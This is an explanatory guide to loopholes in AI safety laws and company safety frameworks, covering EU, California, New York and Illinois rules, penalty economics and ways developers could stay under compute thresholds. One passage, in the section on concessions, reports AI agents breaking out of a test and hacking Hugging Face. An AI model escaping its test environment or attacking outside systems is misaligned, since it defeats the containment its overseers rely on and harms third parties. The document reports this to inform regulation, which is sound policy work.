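# Finding and closing loopholes in AI safety laws and company safety frameworks

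## What a loophole is and which AI safety rules can have one

AI safety rules are the laws and company policies that set out what developers of powerful AI models must test, publish, report and protect. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest models. The leading developers have also written their own policies, known as safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find one. These laws and policies rely on definitions, numerical cutoffs, exemptions and self-assessments. A developer can follow the exact wording of such a clause and still cause what its drafters wanted to prevent.

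### Loopholes, gaps and avoision

A *loophole* is a way to comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A *drafting gap* is a case that a rule should cover but doesn't, whether or not anyone has exploited it. For example, if drafters forget to include a type of accident in a reporting duty, the authorities won't hear about such accidents even from firms that act in good faith.

Tax lawyers have long distinguished *avoidance*, which lawfully reduces a tax bill, from *evasion*, which breaks the law. Putting savings in a tax-free account is avoidance, while hiding an account abroad is evasion. Conduct on the line between them is called *avoision*. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to the EU's AI Act and catalogues only strategies that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent and make economic sense for the firm.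 It cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, while the Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to avoid the Act's duties, but to stay within its wording while doing so.

Yew and colleagues give an example from outside AI, the Chrysler PT Cruiser. Chrysler designed the 2001 model to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, however, so by Yew and colleagues' account the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to turn them back into light trucks. The seat removal may actually have been Ford's practice rather than Chrysler's. Ford did this with its Transit Connect van, and a US appeals court decided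 in 2019 that the vans had owed the truck duty all along, which shows that apparent compliance can turn out to be a breach.

The AI Act covers "machine-based" systems designed to work with some autonomy. A firm might try a similar tactic here by adding a "human veneer", in which a person formally takes each decision on the machine's advice, and then arguing that the system falls outside the definition. People tend to over-rely on such advice, so the risk might hardly change. This is a hypothesis. In 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision in response to the Act, and argued from older cases, like the car, that it is plausible.

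Whether something is a loophole depends on what the rule is for. The purpose of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced or "frontier" models, is fairly clear from its opening findings. Lawmakers wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up with $50 million in revenue that avoids the heavier duties is therefore using the law as intended. A large company that moved its model into a small subsidiary to get the same treatment would be defeating that purpose, so the revenue test counts the income of all affiliates. Lawmakers deliberately limited the heavier duties to larger companies, conceding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

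The purpose of the EU's AI Act is harder to identify because the Act aims to promote innovation and also to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A broad reading of an exemption can serve innovation at the expense of safety.

### Rules and standards

Legal writers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what is allowed, from standards, which leave that to a later judgement about the facts. "Drive no faster than 100 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a speed that is reasonable in the conditions" is a standard. Someone driving at 99 km/h on black ice complies with the rule but almost certainly breaks the standard. However, nobody can know beforehand exactly what speed a court will accept as reasonable.

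AI law has the same trade-off. A precise rule makes it clear to honest firms what they must do, but it also lets firms looking for a way out see exactly where its limits are. A standard is harder to design around, but it leaves everyone less certain about what the law requires and makes more work for the enforcer, who has to argue each case on its facts.

The EU combines a standard with a numerical rule. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the standard is that a general-purpose model belongs in the most demanding class, "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the numerical rule, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model above that line may argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European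 Commission may also designate a model below the line, so keeping a very capable model just under it does not guarantee that the model stays out of the class.

California, New York and Illinois decide which models their laws cover by a number alone, 10^26 operations, and no official can add a model that falls short of it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, all of which favour fixed rules.

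AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency rather than prescriptive rules, because AI changes faster than such rules can track. That may well be correct, but disclosure duties also need triggers and definitions.

### What training compute is

Most of these triggers are based on *training compute*. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers run text through the model piece by piece and adjust those numbers to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions. One such calculation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

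Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is slightly under the EU's line and about a tenth of the way to the American one.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a computer's speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of nine frontier AI texts, describes the thresholds as operations "per second". A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. Both training runs would use the same amount of compute, so the law would treat them alike.

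The three state laws count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The EU text refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a proxy for danger, and developers can keep the count low without making a model much less capable.

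### The laws in December 2026

The table is current as of early December 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted their laws, but the duties in those laws do not yet apply.

| Text | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
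| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus model evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | Same | Same | Same |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All frontier developers: transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: publish and follow a safety framework, report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
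| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and an ownership disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | State Attorney General; the state emergency management agency administers the law | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
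| Company safety frameworks | Capability thresholds that the company chooses | Tests and safeguards that the company chooses | None, unless a law makes the framework binding | The company, or the state Attorney General where such a law applies | When the company adopts it |

Older summaries of these laws are often wrong now. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that depends on how people use an AI system rather than on how much compute went into the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties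 for general-purpose models, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* dates to 2 August 2025, or change the figure of 10^25.

A start date is also a boundary that a reviewer should test. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Each postponement therefore increases the number of older systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

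New York's law changed even more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's definitions almost word for word. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, still gives the earlier harm threshold of 100 deaths. The current threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion.

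Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common template and the mandatory audit as the main addition.

The California act, the New York bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appear to have a gap in their penalty clauses. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to a *large* frontier developer. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would break the law by not reporting a critical safety incident, but the Attorney General could not seek that penalty. The drafters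 may have wanted to spare smaller firms, but then it is odd that they imposed the duty on those firms at all.

A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. With a fine that small, a firm may find it cheaper to break a rule openly than to devise a way around it, though fines for several violations would add up.

Congress could still override the state laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms (a standard, in the terms used above), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard only as a possible result of the midterm elections.

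### How a voluntary framework becomes a legal commitment

Safety frameworks began as promises. Leading AI companies, 20 by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the larger developers published frameworks though no law required them to. A company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment.

SB 53 changed that for large frontier developers without prescribing the safeguards. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous, the safeguards they then apply, the security of model weights and the response to incidents. If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. A developer must also not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance,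 unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. For example, if a framework promises a test by outside experts before each release and the company skips it, the company has not just broken a promise but, since 1 January 2026, committed a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. New York will make frameworks binding in the same way from January 2027, and its law requires a description "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version. Illinois will make frameworks binding from January 2028, with an outside auditor checking compliance every year.

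In the EU, a framework has a weaker status. The AI Act requires model evaluation and risk mitigation but not a framework. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance, suggests one. A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. If a developer does sign, the Commission takes its commitments into account when setting a fine.

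The American approach therefore depends entirely on what the company wrote. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard, so a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. A large developer may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

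## Setting up a review of a draft rule

Almost any draft law contains odd wording, most of it harmless. To find the wording that matters, a reviewer should first write down the rule's purpose, which passages determine who has what obligations, who might exploit those passages, and what they would gain.

### State the purpose

The statement of a rule's aim must be specific enough to settle cases, and "Make AI safe" is too vague for that. Ziosi and colleagues describe the aim of California's SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and the law's findings include a second aim, to avoid burdening smaller companies. A usable statement for SB 53 would be: "The state and the public should learn about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, at little cost to companies that do not build them."

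A reviewer can test a case against that sentence. Suppose a developer uses its best model internally and never releases it. The state should still learn about the risks, so a law that applied only on release would have a gap. SB 53 partly closes that gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

When a law has several purposes, as the EU's AI Act does, the reviewer should note which purpose each clause serves. Otherwise, if one person calls a use of the research exemption a loophole and another calls it innovation, they have no way to settle the disagreement.

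### List the triggers, definitions, exemptions and judgements

The next step is an inventory. These are examples from SB 53, with a question that each one raises.

| Type of clause | Example in SB 53 | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates | Can a developer stay below the figure without changing what its model can do? |
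| Definition | To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party | What happens if only the developer's own staff use it? |
| Exemption | Catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form | Who decides what is similar? |
| Judgement left to the firm | The developer describes how it determines that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures | What stops it from choosing the convenient answer? |

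The judgements are the easiest to miss because they are written in ordinary words such as "reasonable", "material" and "as appropriate". For example, a large developer must send its summaries on internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

It also helps to trace each defined term to every duty that uses it. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" appears in the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblowers, so a narrow definition weakens all of them.

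### Choose whose conduct to imagine

Different people will want different things from the same clause, so the reviewer should read the inventory several times, each time as someone else.

A large developer has lawyers, subsidiaries and some control over timing. It can't plausibly get under the thresholds, so it will look for loopholes in the parts of the rule that depend on judgement.

A small developer may fall below the thresholds without trying. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this problem in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted in its September analysis of SB 53. They quoted the governor's expert working group, which had warned that small entities such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The working group also feared that a size test would catch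 huge companies in other industries that were only exploring AI. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem because its revenue test applies only to companies above the compute threshold.

A downstream modifier is a company that adapts someone else's model. Under the AI Act, it takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues suggest that it might avoid those duties by using carefully written prompts, instead of further training, to get much the same behaviour, and then arguing that it had not substantially modified the system.

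Finally, an official might misuse the law. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. An Attorney General with a grudge could have used that power to target a particular company, or spared a friendly one. The draft limited this danger by barring the Attorney General from adding less well-resourced developers without new legislation. Lawmakers later removed the power, which was also the quickest way to fix a threshold that had stopped working. The state's Office of Emergency Services can still designate federal laws or guidance to stand in for parts of SB 53. The federal text must be at least as strict, so a reviewer should ask who could object if an official accepted a weaker one.

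### Test each strategy

The reviewer can now combine the list of clauses and the list of people into strategies. Yew and colleagues keep a strategy only if it passes three tests. It must comply with the letter of the law, which excludes plain fraud such as falsifying a record of training compute. It must run against the law's purpose, which excludes a start-up simply being small. And it must make economic sense, which excludes any scheme that costs more than compliance.

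They sort what remains into three tiers, according to how much of the law the firm escapes:

- *Scope.* The firm arranges its affairs so that the law doesn't apply at all. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.
- *Exemptions.* The firm does something the law covers but claims an exception, such as the AI Act's exceptions for research and open-source models. Japan hunted whales for years under a scientific research exemption.
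- *Categories.* The firm accepts that the law applies and aims for a lighter class. A company might market a tutoring product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because the Act treats education as a high-risk use. Selective testing, which makes a model look less capable than it is, also belongs here.

It makes sense to start with scope, because a firm that succeeds there has no duties left to avoid.

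The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could wrap a layer of traditional software around an AI system and claim this exclusion, a tactic they call "reverse AI washing".

A recruitment company could have a language model score every CV overnight and save the scores in a table. During the day, employers would use a simple program that looks up the scores and lists everyone above 70. The company could argue that employers are using ordinary software with a rule that a person wrote. The arrangement defeats the Act's purpose, since a model still decides who gets an interview. The company would also save money if the arrangement cost less than compliance.

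Its compliance with the letter of the Act is more doubtful. If a model produced the scores, people did not "solely" define the rules, and the overnight scoring looks like an AI system whatever happens to its output afterwards. The "human veneer" described earlier has a similar weakness. The Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, so it seems to cover a system that only advises. Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers clarify both points, which would be easy.

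A firm could also try to avoid the Act by running its model outside the EU. The Act covers providers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU, so the firm might have an employee abroad read the output and send only the employee's decision to Europe. The preamble extends the Act to output *intended* for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. The firm would reply that only a human decision had crossed the border. Google made a related argument in a case under the Illinois biometric privacy law, saying that the conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. European courts could well reason the same way.

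When Yew and colleagues wrote their taxonomy of avoidance strategies, no court had interpreted the AI Act, and they had found little avoidance in practice. They accepted that some of the strategies might turn out to be implausible. A reviewer can therefore use the taxonomy to generate hypotheses, but still has to assess each one.

### Work out what escape is worth

The economic test needs numbers, even rough ones. Consider first a firm that is thinking of breaking a rule openly. Looking only at money, this pays if

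C > p × n × F,

where C is the cost of complying, F the maximum penalty for one violation, n the number of violations, and p the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose that maximum.

Take an imaginary developer that must have outsiders test a model before release. Assume that:

- the developer has $10 billion in annual revenue;
- the test delays the release by one week;
- the model would bring in $1 billion a year, of which a fifth is profit, and the developer never recovers the lost week;
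- the chance of detection and a maximum fine is 25%;
- there is one violation.

The delay then costs $1 billion × 7/365 × 0.2, or about $3.8 million. The table compares this with the fines under SB 53, an earlier draft of SB 53 with a higher maximum, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, assuming that each requires the test.

| | SB 53 | Earlier draft of SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
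| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million | $300 million (3% of turnover) |
| Expected penalty at 25% | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $75 million |
| Chance of detection needed to make compliance cheaper | Impossible, even at 100% | 38% | 1.3% |

Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove 16 separate violations before the expected fine exceeded the cost of the delay, compared with two under the earlier draft.

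The EU figure probably overstates the deterrent, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the chance of detection would need to be about 13% to deter a violation. Yew and colleagues compare compliance costs with a maximum fine of 7% of revenue, but that tier applies only to practices the Act bans outright, so a developer that skipped a model evaluation would not face it.

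The chance of detection is the weakest estimate in this calculation. Late amendments in California probably lowered it by dropping independent audits and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Attorney General now depends largely on what companies publish and on employees who work on safety. The calculation also leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers, any of which could cost a developer far more than $1 million.

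In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because the penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, not for the deaths.

For lawful avoidance, p becomes the chance that a court rejects the firm's reading of the law, and the firm must add the cost of the arrangement. A developer facing a $300 million fine has much more reason to pay lawyers for a defensible reading than one facing a $1 million fine. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the wording of a text like the AI Act, and look hard at detection and penalties in a text like SB 53.

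### Separate oversights from concessions

Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy, but a company that gets a clause changed before adoption doesn't need a loophole afterwards. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether a gap is a mistake or the result of a deal. Drafters will often fix a mistake when someone points it out, but a deal has supporters, and changing it takes a new political majority.

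The drafting history usually helps with a review. SB 53 began with the failure of SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The working group he then set up advised against thresholds based on developer size.

Senator Scott Wiener had written both bills. In July 2025 he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would become a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. At that point the only threshold was compute. A week later he agreed to add a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid over-burdening start-ups, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The developer Anthropic had recently used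 the same figure in its own proposal. The July changes also included yearly independent audits from 2030.

By 5 September the bill looked quite different. The committee's September analysis lists these changes, among others, and explains that lawmakers made them "to address opposition concerns":

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The audits disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
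- The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.
- Theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it led to death or injury.

It is harder to establish who asked for which changes. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the lighter duties for companies under $500 million came partly at the technology industry's request. Yet the Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups opposed the size test in their letter. The industry may have been divided, since large developers gain nothing from an exemption for their smaller rivals. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

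Lawmakers knew what the revenue threshold would do. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records Assembly member Diane Dixon pointing out on 11 September that bad actors with less than $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that "you're always striking a balance". The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The threshold was therefore a concession, and a reviewer who presented it as a discovery would tell the legislature nothing new. The September text also partly offset the concession by giving frontier developers below the threshold a basic reporting duty that they did not have under the July package.

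Contractors were also deliberately removed from the whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and about protecting too many people.

The penalty gap described earlier looks more like an oversight. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. This made sense in July, when the bill imposed duties only on large developers. The September amendments gave smaller developers duties of their own but did not extend the penalty to them. At the hearing, Wiener stressed that smaller companies would still have obligations, and nobody mentioned that the state couldn't fine them for ignoring these. This suggests an oversight but doesn't prove one, since someone may have quietly wanted the result.

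A sponsor's apparent confusion is weaker evidence. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protects employees who report a danger before any harm occurs. He thought it would apply "before or after", and the newspaper took this as a sign that he didn't know his own bill. But his answer seems correct for substantial dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk", because the law protects reports of those dangers and a risk exists before the harm does.

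Concessions are still worth recording, along with the reasons lawmakers gave for them, because later events can reopen them. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and that Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

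### Grade the evidence

"This clause has a loophole" can mean that a lawyer has thought of an odd reading, or that a court has found a company using one. Reviewers can sort such claims into five grades. Japan's research whaling illustrates the grades well because it passed through all five.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Japanese whaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible reading | The wording arguably allows the conduct | The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research |
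| 2. Incentive | Somebody would gain from it | Commercial whaling was banned, but Japan could sell the meat from research whaling |
| 3. Consistent behaviour | Somebody acts as an avoider would, though other explanations remain | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
| 4. Documented intent | A statement or document shows that escape was the aim | In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency told parliament that the programme was needed for a stable supply of whale meat |
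| 5. Official finding | A court or regulator has concluded that the conduct was avoidance | In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research |

The recruitment company with its overnight scores is at grade 1, and a calculation like the one above could raise it to grade 2. Most of the strategies Yew and colleagues describe were at grade 1 or 2 in 2025.

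Grade 3 needs the most care. A developer whose model ends up just below a compute threshold may be avoiding the law, or it may have run out of chips. To tell these apart, a reviewer would want to know what the developer had planned before the threshold existed, or whether several developers stopped at the same point.

How much evidence is needed depends on how it will be used. A possible reading is enough to justify adding a clarifying sentence to a draft, because the sentence is easy to add and doing so accuses nobody. Publicly accusing a named company of avoidance should require documented intent or an official finding. A company that simply fails to file a required report isn't using a loophole, because no reading of the law allows that. A start-up below the revenue threshold isn't using one either, if lawmakers meant to exclude it.

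## Testing compute thresholds and other numerical cutoffs

Even a precise threshold, such as 10^26 operations, can be evaded, because the developer does the counting and some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to the count. To test a cutoff, a reviewer has to find out exactly which operations it includes and then look for capable models that would fall below it.

### Why legislators chose training compute

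The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it will apply the AI Act, call compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure at present.

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's predictions improve regularly as training compute increases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, also points to the link between training compute and scores on standard tests.

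Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve chips before a large training run. The AI Act relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25, which can be before training starts. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. The Commission's draft guidelines, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), also called benchmarks too immature to decide which models count as general-purpose.

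The Commission uses a second, much lower cutoff to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10^22, but the Commission raised the figure because academics and non-profits had made several of the smaller models it had used as reference points. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify however much compute its training took, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if it falls below 10^23.

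### Four ways to gain capability without adding to the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) is the fullest study of how developers could get around compute thresholds. It examines four techniques, estimates how much compute each could save and proposes a repair for each. The estimates date from early 2025 and rest on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The US rule it analyses is a 2023 executive order, since revoked by President Trump, that used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

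Fine-tuning normally adjusts what a model already does and takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. But a developer could stop the original run below the threshold, continue training on general material, and call the second stage fine-tuning. If the law counted only the compute from the first stage, it would not cover the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch such disguised training without catching the tens of thousands of people who adapt open models. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. In the data they used, a model's error on test text (its "loss") varied by about 1% by chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. By their reading of a well-known scaling law, loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15. A 2% improvement then takes

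0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute,

or 14.4% more, which they rounded to 15%. Under their repair, fine-tuning counts towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one go or in instalments.

The 14.4% figure understates the extra compute needed for a real 2% reduction in loss. The formula assumes that compute can reduce the whole loss, but the scaling law includes a constant part that no amount of compute removes. On some tasks, however, much less compute can make a large difference. One method reportedly improved a model's results greatly with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would miss a small amount of training that taught a model one dangerous skill.

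**Reuse of an existing model.** In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns from text produced by a larger "teacher" model and acquires much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Related methods in reinforcement learning let a new model learn from one that has already mastered a task.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut compute by a factor of up to about 10, which is best read as an upper limit because the results behind it vary a lot. In one set of experiments, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The reductions of around 10-fold come largely from reinforcement learning, where one student model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Some of their other examples are student models that were 7 to 10 times smaller than their teachers, but not necessarily as capable.

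They suggest that the law either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The first option is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate. It would also cover a developer that trained a very large teacher, never released it and sold only the student.

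A developer can also use **model expansion**, which means adding untrained parameters to a small trained model and training the larger result. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Published compute savings range from 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. The proposed fix is to halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth if legislators want to be cautious.

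This repair seems the least necessary of the four. If the law counts the compute used to train the original small model, as the EU's does, it leaves out only a gain in efficiency. Developers find more efficient training methods all the time, and a separate threshold for each would soon be unworkable.

Running a trained model is called *inference*. A developer can improve the model's answers without further training by using more inference compute on each one, for example by having the model write a hundred solutions and picking the best.

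Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point. Mathematics and coding continue to improve, and using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute on them has about the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

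They recommend converting the extra compute used per request into equivalent training compute and adding it to the count. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raises this to 10^15, they treat the increase as equivalent to 100 times more training compute, which brings the model to 10^26. They describe the increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as 1,000 times, but it is 10,000 times. An increase to 10^14 would match their conversion rate and also bring the model to 10^26.

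A bigger problem with the recommendation is that the amount of inference depends on choices made after release, often by customers, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. A training threshold works because training compute is fixed before release. Cost limits the loophole somewhat, because a firm that spends 1,000 times more on every answer will struggle to serve millions of people. That is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, since an attacker may need only a few very good answers.

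### What reinforcement learning has changed

OpenAI had recently released o1, the first prominent *reasoning model*, when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces the successful ones. All the leading developers now build reasoning models, which affects the early-2025 estimates in several ways.

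Extra inference, then a possible way around the law, is now an ordinary product feature, so relying on it doesn't suggest that a developer is trying to avoid the law. The exchange rates are also out of date. They come mostly from experiments in which a model made many separate attempts, and a model that has learned to reason may gain performance from extra inference at a quite different rate.

A 15% rule made sense when fine-tuning rarely exceeded 1% of training compute, but reinforcement learning for a reasoning model can take a much larger share. A rule designed to find disguised retraining might therefore catch normal product development. This is a reason to count all of a developer's own training from the first operation, as California does, and to apply percentage tests only to firms that modify someone else's model.

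Outsiders have also found it harder to check the training compute of reasoning models. Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, but it does not do this for reasoning models because their scores partly reflect compute used at inference. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to make them small, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

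### What the EU and California count

The AI Act's preamble defines cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission's guidelines list these activities. California's SB 53 has no such list, only a sentence naming the original training run and the developer's later modifications.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
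|---|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, since it adds to capability | Counts by name |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
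| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Not mentioned |

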